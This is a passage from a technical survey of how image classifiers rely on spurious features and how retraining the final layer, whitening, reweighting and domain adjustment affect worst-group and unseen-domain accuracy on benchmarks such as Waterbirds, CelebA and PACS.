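The factor *β*(*yᵢ*) is one divided by the number of held-out images with label *yᵢ*, which balances the classes. The setting *γ* controls how much more weight images with low *p̂* get. With *γ* = 4.4, an image with *p̂* = 0.05 gets about 60 times the weight of one in the same class with *p̂* = 0.99. Retraining minimizes the weighted loss plus a penalty on the new head's distance from the old one, which limits the damage to the majority groups.

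At this value of *γ*, the four Waterbirds groups carried 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, although their shares of the training images range from 1% to 73%. AFR thus comes close to balancing the groups without group labels on the training images. However, Qiu and colleagues used a group-labelled validation set to choose *γ* and the penalty, so someone must still know the spurious feature. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes a later variant that scales the weight of misclassified held-out examples by an estimate of the network's uncertainty.

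### Where the free lunch came from

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), a team that included two of the three researchers behind the free lunch, later tried to explain it in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They began with a hypothesis about neural collapse, in which the representations of all training examples in a class shrink towards the class average. The majority group would dominate that average and bias the head. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, so a max-margin head fitted to them might treat the groups more equally.

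The evidence went against each step of the max-margin argument. The measure of collapse, which compares the spread within classes to the spread between them, should have approached zero but did not on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Margins did not predict accuracy well either. The correlation between a group's smallest margin on the held-out data and its test accuracy was about 0.3 on Waterbirds, 0.5 on CelebA and close to zero on CivilComments. After ten times the usual number of steps, the refitted head had still not converged to the max-margin head. The argument therefore describes a direction in which training moves the head, but in practice training ends well before the head reaches the max-margin solution.

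Hill and colleagues then varied the group ratio, which is the number of minority examples divided by the number of majority examples. They set it to values from 0.05 to 1.0 separately for the training data and the held-out data. They kept the amount of data in each stage fixed and compared the results with an ERM network trained on both parts together. Refitting the head clearly helped only when the held-out data had a higher group ratio than the training data, and it made the network worse when the ratio was lower.

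Worst-group accuracy after refitting also correlated with the ERM networks' worst-group accuracy across the group ratios. The average correlation was 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but only about 0.75 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI. These correlations are weaker evidence than the direct comparison because they cover only five ratios and do not separate the effect of a better head from that of better features.

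With the datasets' natural proportions and no balancing, a new head was never clearly better than ERM. The earlier gains on Waterbirds can be explained by the main comparison's use of validation images with better-balanced groups. On CelebA and CivilComments, the ERM baseline had balanced its classes by drawing rare examples more often, which can badly damage a whole network over a long training run. Refitting only the head avoids that damage, so the new head recovered accuracy that a better ERM recipe would not have lost. On this account, AFR works because its weights balance the groups indirectly. A few combinations on CelebA and CivilComments still beat every ERM network by more than one standard deviation, so group balance may not be the whole explanation.

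Perfect balance is not always best, either. On MultiNLI, accuracy in the worst group fell as the group ratio approached 1.

### Changing the scale instead of the data

Whitening addresses the other cause of the problem, which is that high-variance directions need smaller weights to influence the output. It gives every direction a variance of 1, so a weight of a given size has the same influence in any direction. Because whitening is linear and invertible, every head on the whitened representation has an exact equivalent on the original one. Whitening therefore adds no information and only changes which head the fitting procedure selects.

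In the simulation above, whitening raised worst-group accuracy to nearly 100% as long as there were fewer noise coordinates than examples, and it kept a large advantage beyond that point. Holstege and colleagues then tested it on fine-tuned networks. They fitted heads to the biased training data with balanced classes and chose the penalty strength by class-balanced validation accuracy, so no step used group labels. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over a head fitted to the raw representation. It also improved the result on CelebA, but the difference on MultiNLI was not statistically significant.

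Rescaling each of the network's output numbers separately, as DFR does, is no substitute for whitening, because the numbers are correlated and some combinations of them keep a much larger variance than others. On Waterbirds, separate rescaling scored 23.6 points below whitening, and so about 10 points below no rescaling.

Whitening also improved DFR and AFR on Waterbirds, but not significantly on the other datasets. DFR's gain may be partly due to the small size of its balanced samples. The validation set in this experiment kept the training set's biased proportions and contained only 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced sample had 52 images instead of the usual 532.

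The method assumes that the high-variance features are the spurious ones. That seems to hold for backgrounds, which fill most of a photograph. On MultiNLI, the spurious feature is the presence of negation words. Holstege and colleagues suggest that this feature may not have high variance and that the task may partly require it. Where the core feature has the largest variance, whitening would remove a helpful preference for it. Whitening can also amplify directions that are mostly noise, so Holstege and colleagues estimate the variances with a method that moderates extreme values.

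### How much weight a rare example needs

Once someone has decided which examples to emphasize, the strength of the emphasis remains open. The usual choice makes up exactly for the imbalance: if one class is four times as common, each example of the rare class counts four times. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that this is too little when data are scarce. Their theory covers two classes that form round Gaussian clouds and a head fitted with squared loss. If *π* is the share of the rare class and *δ* is the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples, the weight that makes the two classes' error rates equal is

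*ρ* = (1 − *π*)/*π* + ((1 − *π*)/*π* − 1) · *δ*/(2*π* − *δ*)

The first term is the usual ratio. With *π* = 0.2 and *δ* = 0.2, the first term is 4 and the second is 3, so the right weight is 7. If *δ* reaches 2*π*, no finite weight makes the error rates equal.

The same theory predicts a lower error rate from weighting than from discarding examples from the common class. For clouds whose centres lie two standard deviations from the midpoint, the formulas give an error rate of 5.5% with the best weight and 9.1% after cutting the common class down to the size of the rare one. The larger weight did much better than the usual ratio on a CelebA hair-texture task and on pictures of planes and trucks when only 20 examples were available.

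This looks like a way to improve DFR, which discards examples. But Hill and colleagues found that on CelebA, DFR did better when it discarded examples than when it weighted them or drew the rare ones more often. The two results may be compatible, because the theory concerns classes rather than groups, and its formula calls for larger weights than those that only make up for the imbalance. None of these experiments tested the corrected weight on groups.

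### When a weaker model supplies the labels

All these methods assume correct class labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies labels that come from a weaker model. Researchers use this setting as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A weak "teacher" learns from a small labelled dataset and then labels a larger one, on which a stronger "student" trains. Both were pretrained image networks with frozen feature extractors, so training changed only their heads.

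In their theory, a student with enough data reliably outperforms its teacher if the minority's share is the same in both datasets. Making the student's data more balanced than the teacher's can reduce the gain, because the student learns the teacher's average behaviour on the student's data, and the teacher is most reliable on the mix of groups it trained on. If the two models represent the groups very differently, the part of the error due to imbalance on a balanced test is proportional to (0.5 − *η*)² for the teacher and (*η′* − *η*)² for the student, where *η* and *η′* are the minority's shares in the teacher's and student's data. With *η* = 0.05, the teacher's term is about 0.2. The student's is zero if *η′* is also 0.05, but it rises to about 0.2 if *η′* is 0.5.

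Experiments on Waterbirds and three other image datasets followed this pattern. When the teacher had trained on biased data, students gained most from data with the same bias, and gained less as their data became more balanced. More balanced data did help students whose teacher had trained on balanced data.

Liu and colleagues' remedy needs no group labels and is almost the reverse of AFR. It retrains the student on the examples it is most confident about, with a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with the teacher less severely. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons and raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by a relative 21%. AFR can emphasize the examples a network gets wrong because it trains on correct labels, but when a biased teacher supplies the labels, the teacher may be wrong where the student disagrees with it.

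The whitening result directly supports the claim that the fault lies in the head, because the same features and the same biased examples gave a head that was 13.5 points better in the worst group. But refitting a head in the ordinary way on more data with the same bias mostly reproduces the old one. Repairing the head requires more information about which feature is core. This can come from group labels, the network's errors on correctly labelled data, or an assumption about variance. All of these methods also assume that ordinary training leaves the core feature in the representation, and Hill and colleagues note that this still has no substantial theoretical justification.

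## Photographs, sketches and new locations: a test on unseen domains

A waterbird on land is a rare combination, but the model has seen similar birds and scenery in training. Domain generalization is a harder test because it changes the look of every image. The model trains on labelled images from several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then must classify images from a domain it has never seen, such as sketches. DFR cannot help here because it needs labelled examples from the test conditions.

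DomainBed is a suite of benchmarks for testing models on unseen domains. PACS has seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Office-Home has 65 classes in art, clip art, product pictures and everyday photographs. VLCS has four domains, each a collection of photographs, and DomainNet has six, including infographics and quick drawings. Each domain serves in turn as the unseen one.

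Special training methods have gained little on these benchmarks. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) quotes DomainBed's finding that no method in the suite beat well-tuned ERM by more than 1% on average. In the original PACS results, reprinted in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026), ERM scored 85.5% and the best alternative scored 86.3%.

### A head that has seen the test domain

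Rosenfeld and colleagues wanted to know whether the features or the head held these networks back. They proceeded as follows:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM on the training domains only, and choose its settings by accuracy on held-out images from those domains.
2. Freeze the feature extractor.
3. Fit a new linear head on labelled images from all the domains, including the one meant to be unseen.
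4. Test on other images from that domain.

They call the third step "cheating" because it uses labels from the test domain, which a legitimate method would not have. For comparison, they also trained a whole network with those labels. If ERM had failed to learn features that work on sketches, the cheating head should gain little, and the cheating network should do far better because it can change its features.

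Retraining the head alone raised accuracy by about 10 to 15 points over the best results obtained without access to the test domain. It usually came close to the network trained with full access and sometimes beat it, though it was about 5 points behind on a few domains. The pattern held for most domains, but Rosenfeld and colleagues published the accuracies as bar charts, without exact figures for each dataset. They concluded that the main bottleneck is finding a robust linear predictor, and that ERM's features may already be good enough.

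The experiment is weaker evidence about core features than it may seem, because the head was trained on labelled sketches and tested on sketches. It could therefore use any regularity that predicts the label among sketches, including one that fails elsewhere. Fitting the head on all domains together limits this but doesn't exclude it. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that a sufficient representation need not contain meaningful features. They did establish that information about the label was linearly available in a domain on which the extractor had never trained.

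### What fine-tuning added

On Waterbirds, the pretrained network does nearly as well without fine-tuning. To test whether this held here, Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a cheating head on the pretrained network's features, without fine-tuning the network. This head often beat honest ERM by a wide margin, but usually by less than the cheating head on fine-tuned features did. On DomainNet, the pretrained features were clearly insufficient. Fine-tuning on some domains had therefore added features that were useful in another.

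*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) shows where a pretrained network falls short when the head is honest. Its ERM baseline trains on three PACS domains with the feature extractor frozen. The second column gives Rosenfeld and colleagues' ERM results with a fine-tuned extractor:

| Unseen PACS domain | Frozen pretrained extractor | Fine-tuned ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 93.2% | 96.7% |
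| Art paintings | 66.0% | 84.3% |
| Cartoons | 51.8% | 79.5% |
| Sketches | 37.6% | 74.9% |

The two experiments differ in more than fine-tuning, so each gap only roughly measures its effect. Still, the frozen features work well on photographs, which make up ImageNet, and do worse as the images look less like photographs. Neither column uses labels from the test domain, so the head may account for some of the shortfall on sketches.

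### DARE: adjusting each domain before fitting the head

Training a linear head on data from the test domain can show that a good linear predictor exists, but we still need a method that finds one without that data. Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed Domain-Adjusted Regression (DARE), which treats each domain as a different transformation of the same underlying representation and tries to undo that transformation.

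Suppose one feature measures how dog-like an image is. In photographs it has mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and in sketches it has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. A threshold of 5 would accept a dog photograph at 7 but reject every ordinary dog sketch, including one at 1.5. After subtracting each domain's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both images are at +1. DARE does this for the whole feature vector by whitening it with a separate mean and covariance for each domain. Holstege and colleagues also used whitening, but on a single dataset.

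The unseen domain is the difficulty. Its mean is unknown, so DARE cannot subtract it. Instead, the method requires a head for which the means do not matter. Let *μₑ* and *Σₑ* be the mean and covariance of the representation in training domain *e*, and let *k* be the number of classes. DARE looks for the weights *β* that minimize the average of

loss(*β*ᵀ *Σₑ*^(−1/2) (*x* − *μₑ*), *y*)

over the training domains, on the condition that the head assigns every class a probability of 1/*k* at the whitened mean *Σₑ*^(−1/2) *μₑ* of each domain. An input that is merely typical of sketches then carries no evidence for any class. At test time, DARE whitens new images with the average of the training domains' adjustments and leaves their mean alone.

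Invariant risk minimization would discard a feature whose relation to the label changes between domains. DARE tries to realign the feature, and removes only the directions in which the domain means differ. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that DARE's solution has the smallest possible worst-case error when the new domain can shift freely in directions where the training domains' means already differed, but only to a limited extent in other directions. The proof also assumes that the feature extractor has reduced the differences between domains to linear ones.

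The averages below give every domain equal weight. All three heads use the same fine-tuned features, and none has seen the test domain.

| Dataset | ERM head | ERM head, training domains weighted equally | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0% | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| PACS | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.9% |
| VLCS | 77.9% | 78.1% | 77.7% |
| DomainNet | 40.1% | 41.9% | 42.4% |

DARE gained about 3 points on Office-Home, 2 on DomainNet, 1 on PACS and nothing on VLCS. These gains are at most a third of the 10 to 15 points available to a cheating head. On DomainNet, most of the gain came from keeping the large domains from dominating the loss.

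The VLCS results are a puzzle for the theory. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the best head for each domain separately and measured how similar these heads were, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. On VLCS, the adjustment raised the similarity from 0.20–0.44 to 0.59–0.72, the largest improvement on the three datasets they measured, but accuracy did not rise. Making the best heads for the known domains more similar evidently does not guarantee a head that works well on a new domain.

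Older methods also did better on frozen features. Invariant risk minimization and group DRO had scored 5 to 10 points below ERM on some DomainNet domains when used to train a whole network, but both beat ERM on that dataset when used to train only the head. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that these objectives damage the features when every layer is trained, though the objectives may just be hard to optimize. Invariant risk minimization's advantage probably came from weighting the domains equally, since a stronger penalty for differences between domains lowered accuracy. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* reports a similar contrast for a newer objective. With a frozen extractor, the objective beat ERM by at least 2 points on average on each of three benchmarks, but it only matched ERM, at about 95%, when a whole ResNet-18 was fine-tuned and tested on photographs.

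### How fine-tuning can distort good features

At about the same time, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) reported a result that seems to contradict this. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, they found that fitting only a head on pretrained features often works better on unfamiliar data than fine-tuning the whole network.

Their explanation uses a network with two linear layers. A simplified version can be calculated by hand. Let *x₁* be the evidence for a dog in the detail of a photograph and *x₂* the same evidence in the lines of a sketch. The extractor computes *r* = *b₁x₁* + *b₂x₂*, the head multiplies *r* by *v*, and the correct output is 2*x₁* + 2*x₂*. Pretraining has set *b₁* = *b₂* = 1, which is ideal because a head of *v* = 2 then gives the correct output for both styles. The training data are all photographs, so *x₂* is always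 0.

If only the head *v* is trained, it settles at 2, and the output for sketches is also correct. Fine-tuning usually starts from a random or zero head and changes *v* and *b₁* together. With very small steps and squared loss, *v*² − *b₁*² stays at its starting value, which is −1 for a zero head. Training ends when *vb₁* = 2, at *v* ≈ 1.25 and *b₁* ≈ 1.60. But *b₂* stays at 1, because *x₂* is always zero in training and *b₂* therefore gets no gradient. The model then outputs the correct value of 2 for a photograph with *x₁* = 1, but only 1.25 for a sketch with *x₂* = 1.

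Kumar and colleagues call this distortion. The features change for inputs like the training data but not for other inputs, so a single head no longer suits both. In this tiny network, a new head can't fully correct the problem. The best compromise for equal numbers of photographs and sketches is *v* ≈ 1.46, which gives outputs of 2.34 and 1.46. A representation with thousands of numbers gives a new head more ways to fit both, and a classifier may still choose the right label despite errors of scale that would matter when predicting a number.

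Kumar and colleagues proved a general lower bound on the error outside the span of the training data. It applies throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early does not avoid the problem. The bound grows with

*φ*² = |(*v₀*·*v*\*)² − (*v*\*·*v*\*)²|

where *v₀* is the initial head and *v*\* the ideal one. This suggests a remedy: fit the head first, then fine-tune everything. In the example, a head that starts at 2 already fits the photographs, so fine-tuning has no error to correct and leaves the features alone.

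They tested the prediction on ten shifts between training and test data. The table shows accuracy on new images from the training distribution ("familiar") and from the shifted distribution ("shifted"). The averages cover all their datasets, including some not listed here.

| Training data → shifted data | Test images | Fine-tuning | Head only | Head first, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
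| DomainNet sketches → other styles | familiar | 84.5% | 89.4% | 91.6% |
| | shifted | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Satellite images, North America → Africa and Europe | familiar | 56.5% | 49.1% | 51.8% |
| | shifted | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1, a near-replica | familiar | 97.3% | 91.8% | 97.5% |
| | shifted | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Average | familiar | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
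| | shifted | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

On familiar images, fine-tuning was about 2 points more accurate than training only the head, but on shifted images it was about 7 points less accurate. It still trailed head-only training, 61.3% to 67.1%, when its stopping point and learning rate were chosen by accuracy on the shifted test data, which would be impossible in practice. Fitting the head first and then fine-tuning had the highest average accuracy on both familiar and shifted images.

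The advantage of leaving the pretrained features unchanged depends on their quality. When an older pretrained network was used to recognize animal types, fine-tuning reached 71% on unfamiliar subtypes, while training only the head reached 66%. The advantage also depends on the size of the shift, as the near-replica of CIFAR-10 shows. On satellite images, every method did badly in Africa and Europe. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the pretrained features were poor for this task, so preserving them would not help.

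The direct measurement of distortion supports the mechanism only modestly. On the animal task, fine-tuning moved the representations of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. Familiar images moved more, as predicted, but in the theory the representations of inputs outside the span of the training data do not move at all. The remedy of fitting the head first had a much clearer effect, reducing both distances to about 0.001.

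These results are compatible with Rosenfeld and colleagues' because the two studies evaluated different heads. Kumar and colleagues measured how well a head trained on familiar images carries over to unfamiliar ones, and found that fine-tuning can hurt this. Fine-tuning mostly helped in Rosenfeld and colleagues' study, which measured whether any linear head could work on the unfamiliar images. Features can shift enough to make the old head less accurate while still holding the information that a new one needs.

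The two teams' results on DomainNet are harder to compare. Kumar and colleagues used a version with only about 20,000 training images and networks pretrained in several ways. They also trained on a single style, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues trained on all but one. Training on several styles may push fine-tuning towards features the styles share, but neither experiment tested this separately.

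*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) argues that fitting the head first only delays the distortion, and that training only the head cannot learn features that pretraining missed. It proposes giving nearly empty features large weights in the output layer, which amplifies their gradients so that they learn quickly while the pretrained features barely move. The result is theoretical and covers small networks.

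*Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning of larger vision transformers often lowers accuracy when labelled data are scarce, even if the head is fitted first, but its figures are mixed. With 2% of the data from SUN, a collection of scenes, fine-tuning after fitting the head raised one large model's accuracy from 21.0% to 34.8%. These tests measure accuracy on the new task, not on an unseen domain, so they do not settle whether fitting the head first protects against domain shift. The method remains in use, for example as the first two stages of *FACT* (2026), a three-stage procedure for fine-tuning pretrained models.

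### Larger models and easier tests

Pretraining has improved so much since 2022 that the original gap on PACS has nearly closed. Zhu and colleagues fitted logistic regression on frozen features, using no images from the test domain. With the largest version they tried of CLIP, which OpenAI pretrained to match images with their captions, the classifier averaged 98.6% over the four domains and reached 95.4% on sketches. With DINOv2, which was pretrained on images without labels, it scored 87.6% using the small version and 96.1% using the large one. Even a head fitted with images from the test domain could hardly improve on the best of these results, so PACS can no longer show whether fine-tuning adds anything.

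One of their results also supports the claim about the head. On the middle-sized DINOv3 model, a head trained on paintings, cartoons and sketches classified only 79.6% of photographs correctly. Zhu and colleagues then appended a numerical encoding of a short description of the style, such as "a pencil sketch", to each image's representation. Because the head is linear and every image in a domain has the same description, this can only shift each class's score by a fixed amount across the whole domain. Accuracy on photographs rose to 90.8%. Since the image features had not changed, much of the error came from a head that handled the difference between styles badly, which is the weakness DARE addresses through the domain means. With the largest CLIP model, the descriptions made no difference on average.

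*Feature contamination* (2024) also found that a ResNet-50 fine-tuned with ERM on three PACS styles mixed together the representations of those styles and of sketches, while in CLIP a linear classifier could separate them easily. CLIP is known for handling new styles well, yet it kept the domains distinguishable, which methods that look for invariant features often try to prevent. CLIP also differs in its training data and objective, so the separation may not be the reason for its success.

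High scores on PACS may also overstate how well these models handle new domains. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) points to evidence that CLIP's pretraining data contained the supposedly unseen domains. Even if the head is trained without sketches, the network beneath it may already have been trained on millions of drawings.

Ordinary training (ERM) still works poorly at new locations. TerraIncognita, another DomainBed dataset, tests whether a model can recognize wild animals in pictures from cameras at locations not seen in training. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that ERM averaged 47.2% on TerraIncognita, and 37.6% at the hardest location, compared with 83.8% on PACS. Rosenfeld and colleagues' four datasets did not include TerraIncognita, so their explanation for the errors on drawings and paintings may not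 apply to the errors on these animal pictures.

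## Pretrained image models: where the core features come from

Izmailov and colleagues fitted new heads both before and after fine-tuning to find out whether core features come from pretraining or from the biased task data. Their survey covers 236 trained networks, with 78 each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 each on satellite images and chest X-rays. The designs range from AlexNet (2012) to large vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. The networks started from weights pretrained on either the usual 1,000-class ImageNet or the larger ImageNet-22k, which has about 22,000 classes.

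### New heads before and after fine-tuning

For the "before" measurement, Izmailov and colleagues left the pretrained network as it was and fitted a head with DFR. The feature extractor had never trained on the biased dataset. They then fine-tuned the network on that dataset and fitted another head. The table gives worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Network | New head before fine-tuning | New head after fine-tuning |
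|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds | ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-22k | 94% | 94.3% |
| CelebA | best network at each stage | 88.3% | 92.2% |

Without training on Waterbirds, the ResNet-50 came within three points of group DRO. Fine-tuning added 4.7 points, or about 3 if we use the 91.1% from the paper's comparison of training methods. It added almost nothing for ConvNeXt Large.

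The ConvNeXt result is less surprising given that many of the bird types in Waterbirds are also classes in ImageNet-22k, so the network had already learned to tell such birds apart during pretraining. Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that core features survive biased training, because a bird representation learned from more than a million other photographs only had to survive fine-tuning on a few thousand biased ones. The dataset can't show whether a network would learn the bird's shape from the biased images alone.

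Measurements taken throughout training are better evidence that core features survive. Izmailov and colleagues fitted new heads at successive points during ERM training. On every image dataset, accuracy with a new head came close to its best within five passes through the data and did not fall afterwards, even where further training made the network's own head worse. These datasets include CelebA and the satellite images, where fine-tuning improved the features of every network they tried.

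On CelebA, the networks learned something about hair colour from biased labels. Gender became harder to decode from many of the representations, even though it was a useful shortcut during training. Perhaps the pretrained networks already represented gender more richly than the task required. On Waterbirds and the satellite images, the spurious feature did not become consistently easier or harder to decode.

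### Random, supervised and self-supervised starting weights

Izmailov and colleagues also kept the architecture fixed and varied the starting weights. They trained ResNet-50s from random weights, weights pretrained on ImageNet with labels, and weights pretrained on the same images without labels by three self-supervised methods (DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins). They then fitted new heads with DFR.

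Supervised pretraining gave the best results overall, but the self-supervised methods were close behind, so learning useful core features evidently does not require ImageNet's labels. Networks trained from random weights did far worse than pretrained ones on Waterbirds and the satellite images, but the gap was much smaller on CelebA.

The CelebA result is the most informative because these networks had no earlier features to preserve, so whatever they represented about hair colour came from the biased data. But CelebA is large and hair colour is a fairly simple feature, so the result may not extend to harder ones. The poor result on Waterbirds is ambiguous. A randomly initialised network might fail there because the images are biased or because there are so few of them. Training on equally few images with balanced backgrounds would distinguish between these explanations.

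### Better networks usually have better core features

Across the survey, a network's average accuracy on the training distribution predicted its worst-group accuracy after DFR. The relation was close to linear on Waterbirds, CelebA and the satellite images, but not on the chest X-rays. Convolutional networks and vision transformers followed the same pattern. The best networks, which reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, were both ConvNeXt Large models pretrained on ImageNet-22k and then on the smaller ImageNet.

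Average accuracy was a poorer predictor of worst-group accuracy with the original head, and networks with better features did not reliably have better heads. On Waterbirds, many networks scored about 20% on the worst group, almost regardless of their average accuracy. On CelebA, the highest worst-group accuracy before DFR was 51%. It came from a ResNet-101 with an average accuracy of 95.45%, while the much larger ConvNeXt XLarge averaged 96.2%.

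This relation holds between networks, and some changes to training can still do harm. MixUp, which varies the training images by blending pairs of them, lowered worst-group accuracy after DFR from 42% to 30% on the satellite images, possibly because these images contain so much fine detail. Random Erasing, which covers a random rectangle of the image with grey, did some harm on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that the rectangle is more likely to hide the whole bird than the whole background. In both cases the loss remained after they fitted a new head, so the damage was in the features.

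### Satellite images

The satellite photographs, which look little like ImageNet's, are a harder test of pretraining. They show 62 types of building or land use, with 34,816 training images from Europe and only 1,582 from Africa. A new head raised a fine-tuned ResNet-50's accuracy in its worst region from 31.4% to 41.6%. Replacing the ResNet-50 with a ConvNeXt Small pretrained on ImageNet-22k raised that accuracy to 50.6%.

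The better network raised the score by about 9 points, and the new head raised it by about 10. Even with strong pretraining and a balanced head, the best score was only about 50%.

The head's 10 points are also hard to interpret. The training images are older than the test images, but the validation images used to fit the new head come from the same years as the test set, so DFR adapts the head to newer images as well as balancing the regions. A region also isn't quite like a misleading background, because the head doesn't have to ignore it and only has to work well in regions with little data.

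### Frozen encoders on Waterbirds

Many newer image models, often called encoders, are good enough that researchers leave them frozen and train only a head. *A²* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) does this with four sizes of DINOv2. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) does it with CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer model that, like CLIP, learns from images and captions. Both papers compare an ordinary head, fitted to biased Waterbirds images, with a DFR head. The CLIP and SigLIP 2 encoders in the table of worst-group accuracies are about the same size as DINOv2 base.

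| Frozen encoder | Ordinary head | DFR head | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 small (21 million parameters) | 72.7% | 90.4% | 17.7 |
| DINOv2 base (86 million) | 84.0% | 94.0% | 10.0 |
| DINOv2 large (300 million) | 89.3% | 97.1% | 7.8 |
| DINOv2 giant (1.1 billion) | 92.8% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
| CLIP | 61.6% | 91.3% | 29.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 67.4% | 92.2% | 24.8 |

None of these encoders had been fine-tuned on the birds, so the low scores in the first column cannot come from training the features on biased data. The problem is mostly in the head, and it is smaller with larger DINOv2 models. Among the three encoders of similar size, the DFR heads score within 3 points of each other, while the ordinary heads are up to 22 points apart. Encoders from which the bird is about equally decodable can evidently differ greatly in how easily the background misleads an ordinary head. Some of the difference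 may come from how the two teams fitted their heads.

Zaazou and Thomas attribute the problem in CLIP and SigLIP 2 to how these models combine objects and backgrounds. They pasted objects onto 300,000 backgrounds and compared the representation of each combined image with the sum of the representations of its parts. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.66 for DINOv2.

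An encoder that ignored the background completely could still get a high score. Its representation of the combined image would be the same as its representation of the object, so the score would be √((1 + *r*)/2), where *r* is the cosine similarity between the object and background representations. That is 0.71 when *r* is 0 and 0.91 when *r* is 0.65. Representations in models like CLIP tend to point in similar directions, which raises *r*, so a high score is only weak evidence that the background is strongly represented. The failures of the ordinary heads are stronger evidence.

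When every training image had a matching background, the ordinary heads fell to 24.5% with CLIP and 21.9% with SigLIP 2. DFR needs some mismatched images to help, so Zaazou and Thomas retrained the encoder. They pasted each of about 5,000 cut-out objects onto many random backgrounds and trained the encoder to give every version of an object the same representation. An ordinary head fitted to the perfectly correlated data then reached 91.8% with CLIP and 92.7% with SigLIP 2. The cut-outs supplied information about which part of the picture matters, which was missing from the biased data.

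### Cats indoors and dogs outdoors

Rammohan and colleagues also used a perfectly correlated task made of real photographs from a collection called MetaShift. In training, all the cats are indoors and all the dogs are outdoors. In the test images the correlation is reversed, so a head that relied only on the setting would do far worse than chance. They fitted ordinary heads on frozen DINOv2 encoders and varied what the encoder received. The table gives worst-group accuracies:

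| DINOv2 encoder | Whole image | Whole image, enlarged | Two crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 60.9% | 68.3% |
| Base | 68.2% | 73.9% | 71.8% |
| Large | 79.2% | 82.4% | 70.6% |
| Giant | 76.8% | not reported | 73.7% |

In the training data, the animal predicted the label no better than the setting did, yet the large encoder's head still classified most of the reversed images correctly. Its reliance on the animal must have come from the encoder, together with the usual tendency of a head to rely on features that need only small weights. This reliance was much weaker with the small encoder.

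Enlarging the images from 224 to 518 pixels across helped every encoder tested, although it added no new detail. DINOv2 divides an image into 14-by-14-pixel patches, so an enlarged image has 1,369 patches instead of 256, and the animal occupies more of them.

The crops come from an attention map, which shows how much each part of the image contributes to the encoder's final representation. Rammohan and colleagues selected two small squares with high attention, enlarged them, and fitted the head to the representations of both. This raised the small encoder's score by 12 points, probably because the head received less information about the room or garden. But cropping lowered the large encoder's score by almost 9 points. Attention is more spread out in larger DINOv2 models. On Waterbirds, 82% of the small model's attention falls inside a box drawn around the bird, compared with 61% for the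 giant model. When the giant model was given crops based on the small model's attention map, the score was 76.6%, almost the same as the giant model's score on whole images.

Rammohan and colleagues also applied DFR here, but they had no balanced data to fit it on, and the resulting heads did worse than ordinary ones at every size. It remains unclear how much of the small encoder's error came from weak animal features and how much from the head.

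An open version of CLIP did much better without a trained head. It compared each picture with two captions, one naming a cat and one naming a dog, and chose the better match. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.8%, so training on the biased data was worse than using no task data. The same approach scored only 46.9% on Waterbirds, perhaps because "waterbird" and "landbird" are much less common in captions than "cat" and "dog".

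### Encoders also record the camera

Pretraining data have biases of their own. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) found that how similarly an encoder represents two pictures depends on what they show and, in part, on the camera that took them and how the files were compressed. The traces that cameras and compression leave in a picture are mostly invisible to people.

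Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Invisible Shortcuts* that encoders learn the traces because the traces help predict labels and captions. For example, in a large collection of captioned web images, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so anything in the pixels that reveals the lens is weak evidence about the caption.

To test this, they recompressed the ImageNet training images with 22 JPEG settings. They assigned one setting to each class, varied the share of images that received their class's setting, and gave the rest random settings. They then trained ResNet-50s on these images. A linear probe on the representation could barely identify the settings when they were random, but it improved as the link between settings and classes grew stronger. It also became better at predicting whether an image had been resized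 and which company made the camera, although the experiment had not linked either to the classes. The networks seem to have kept more fine pixel detail in general.

This experiment also severely tests whether core features survive. When compression predicted the class perfectly, a plot of two classes showed their representations almost completely mixed together and separated by compression setting instead. Accuracy on normal images also fell. However, an added linear layer, trained to hide the compression setting, separated the two classes better. Since a linear layer cannot create information that the representation lacks, some class information had survived. The plot covers only two classes, so it gives little idea of how much.

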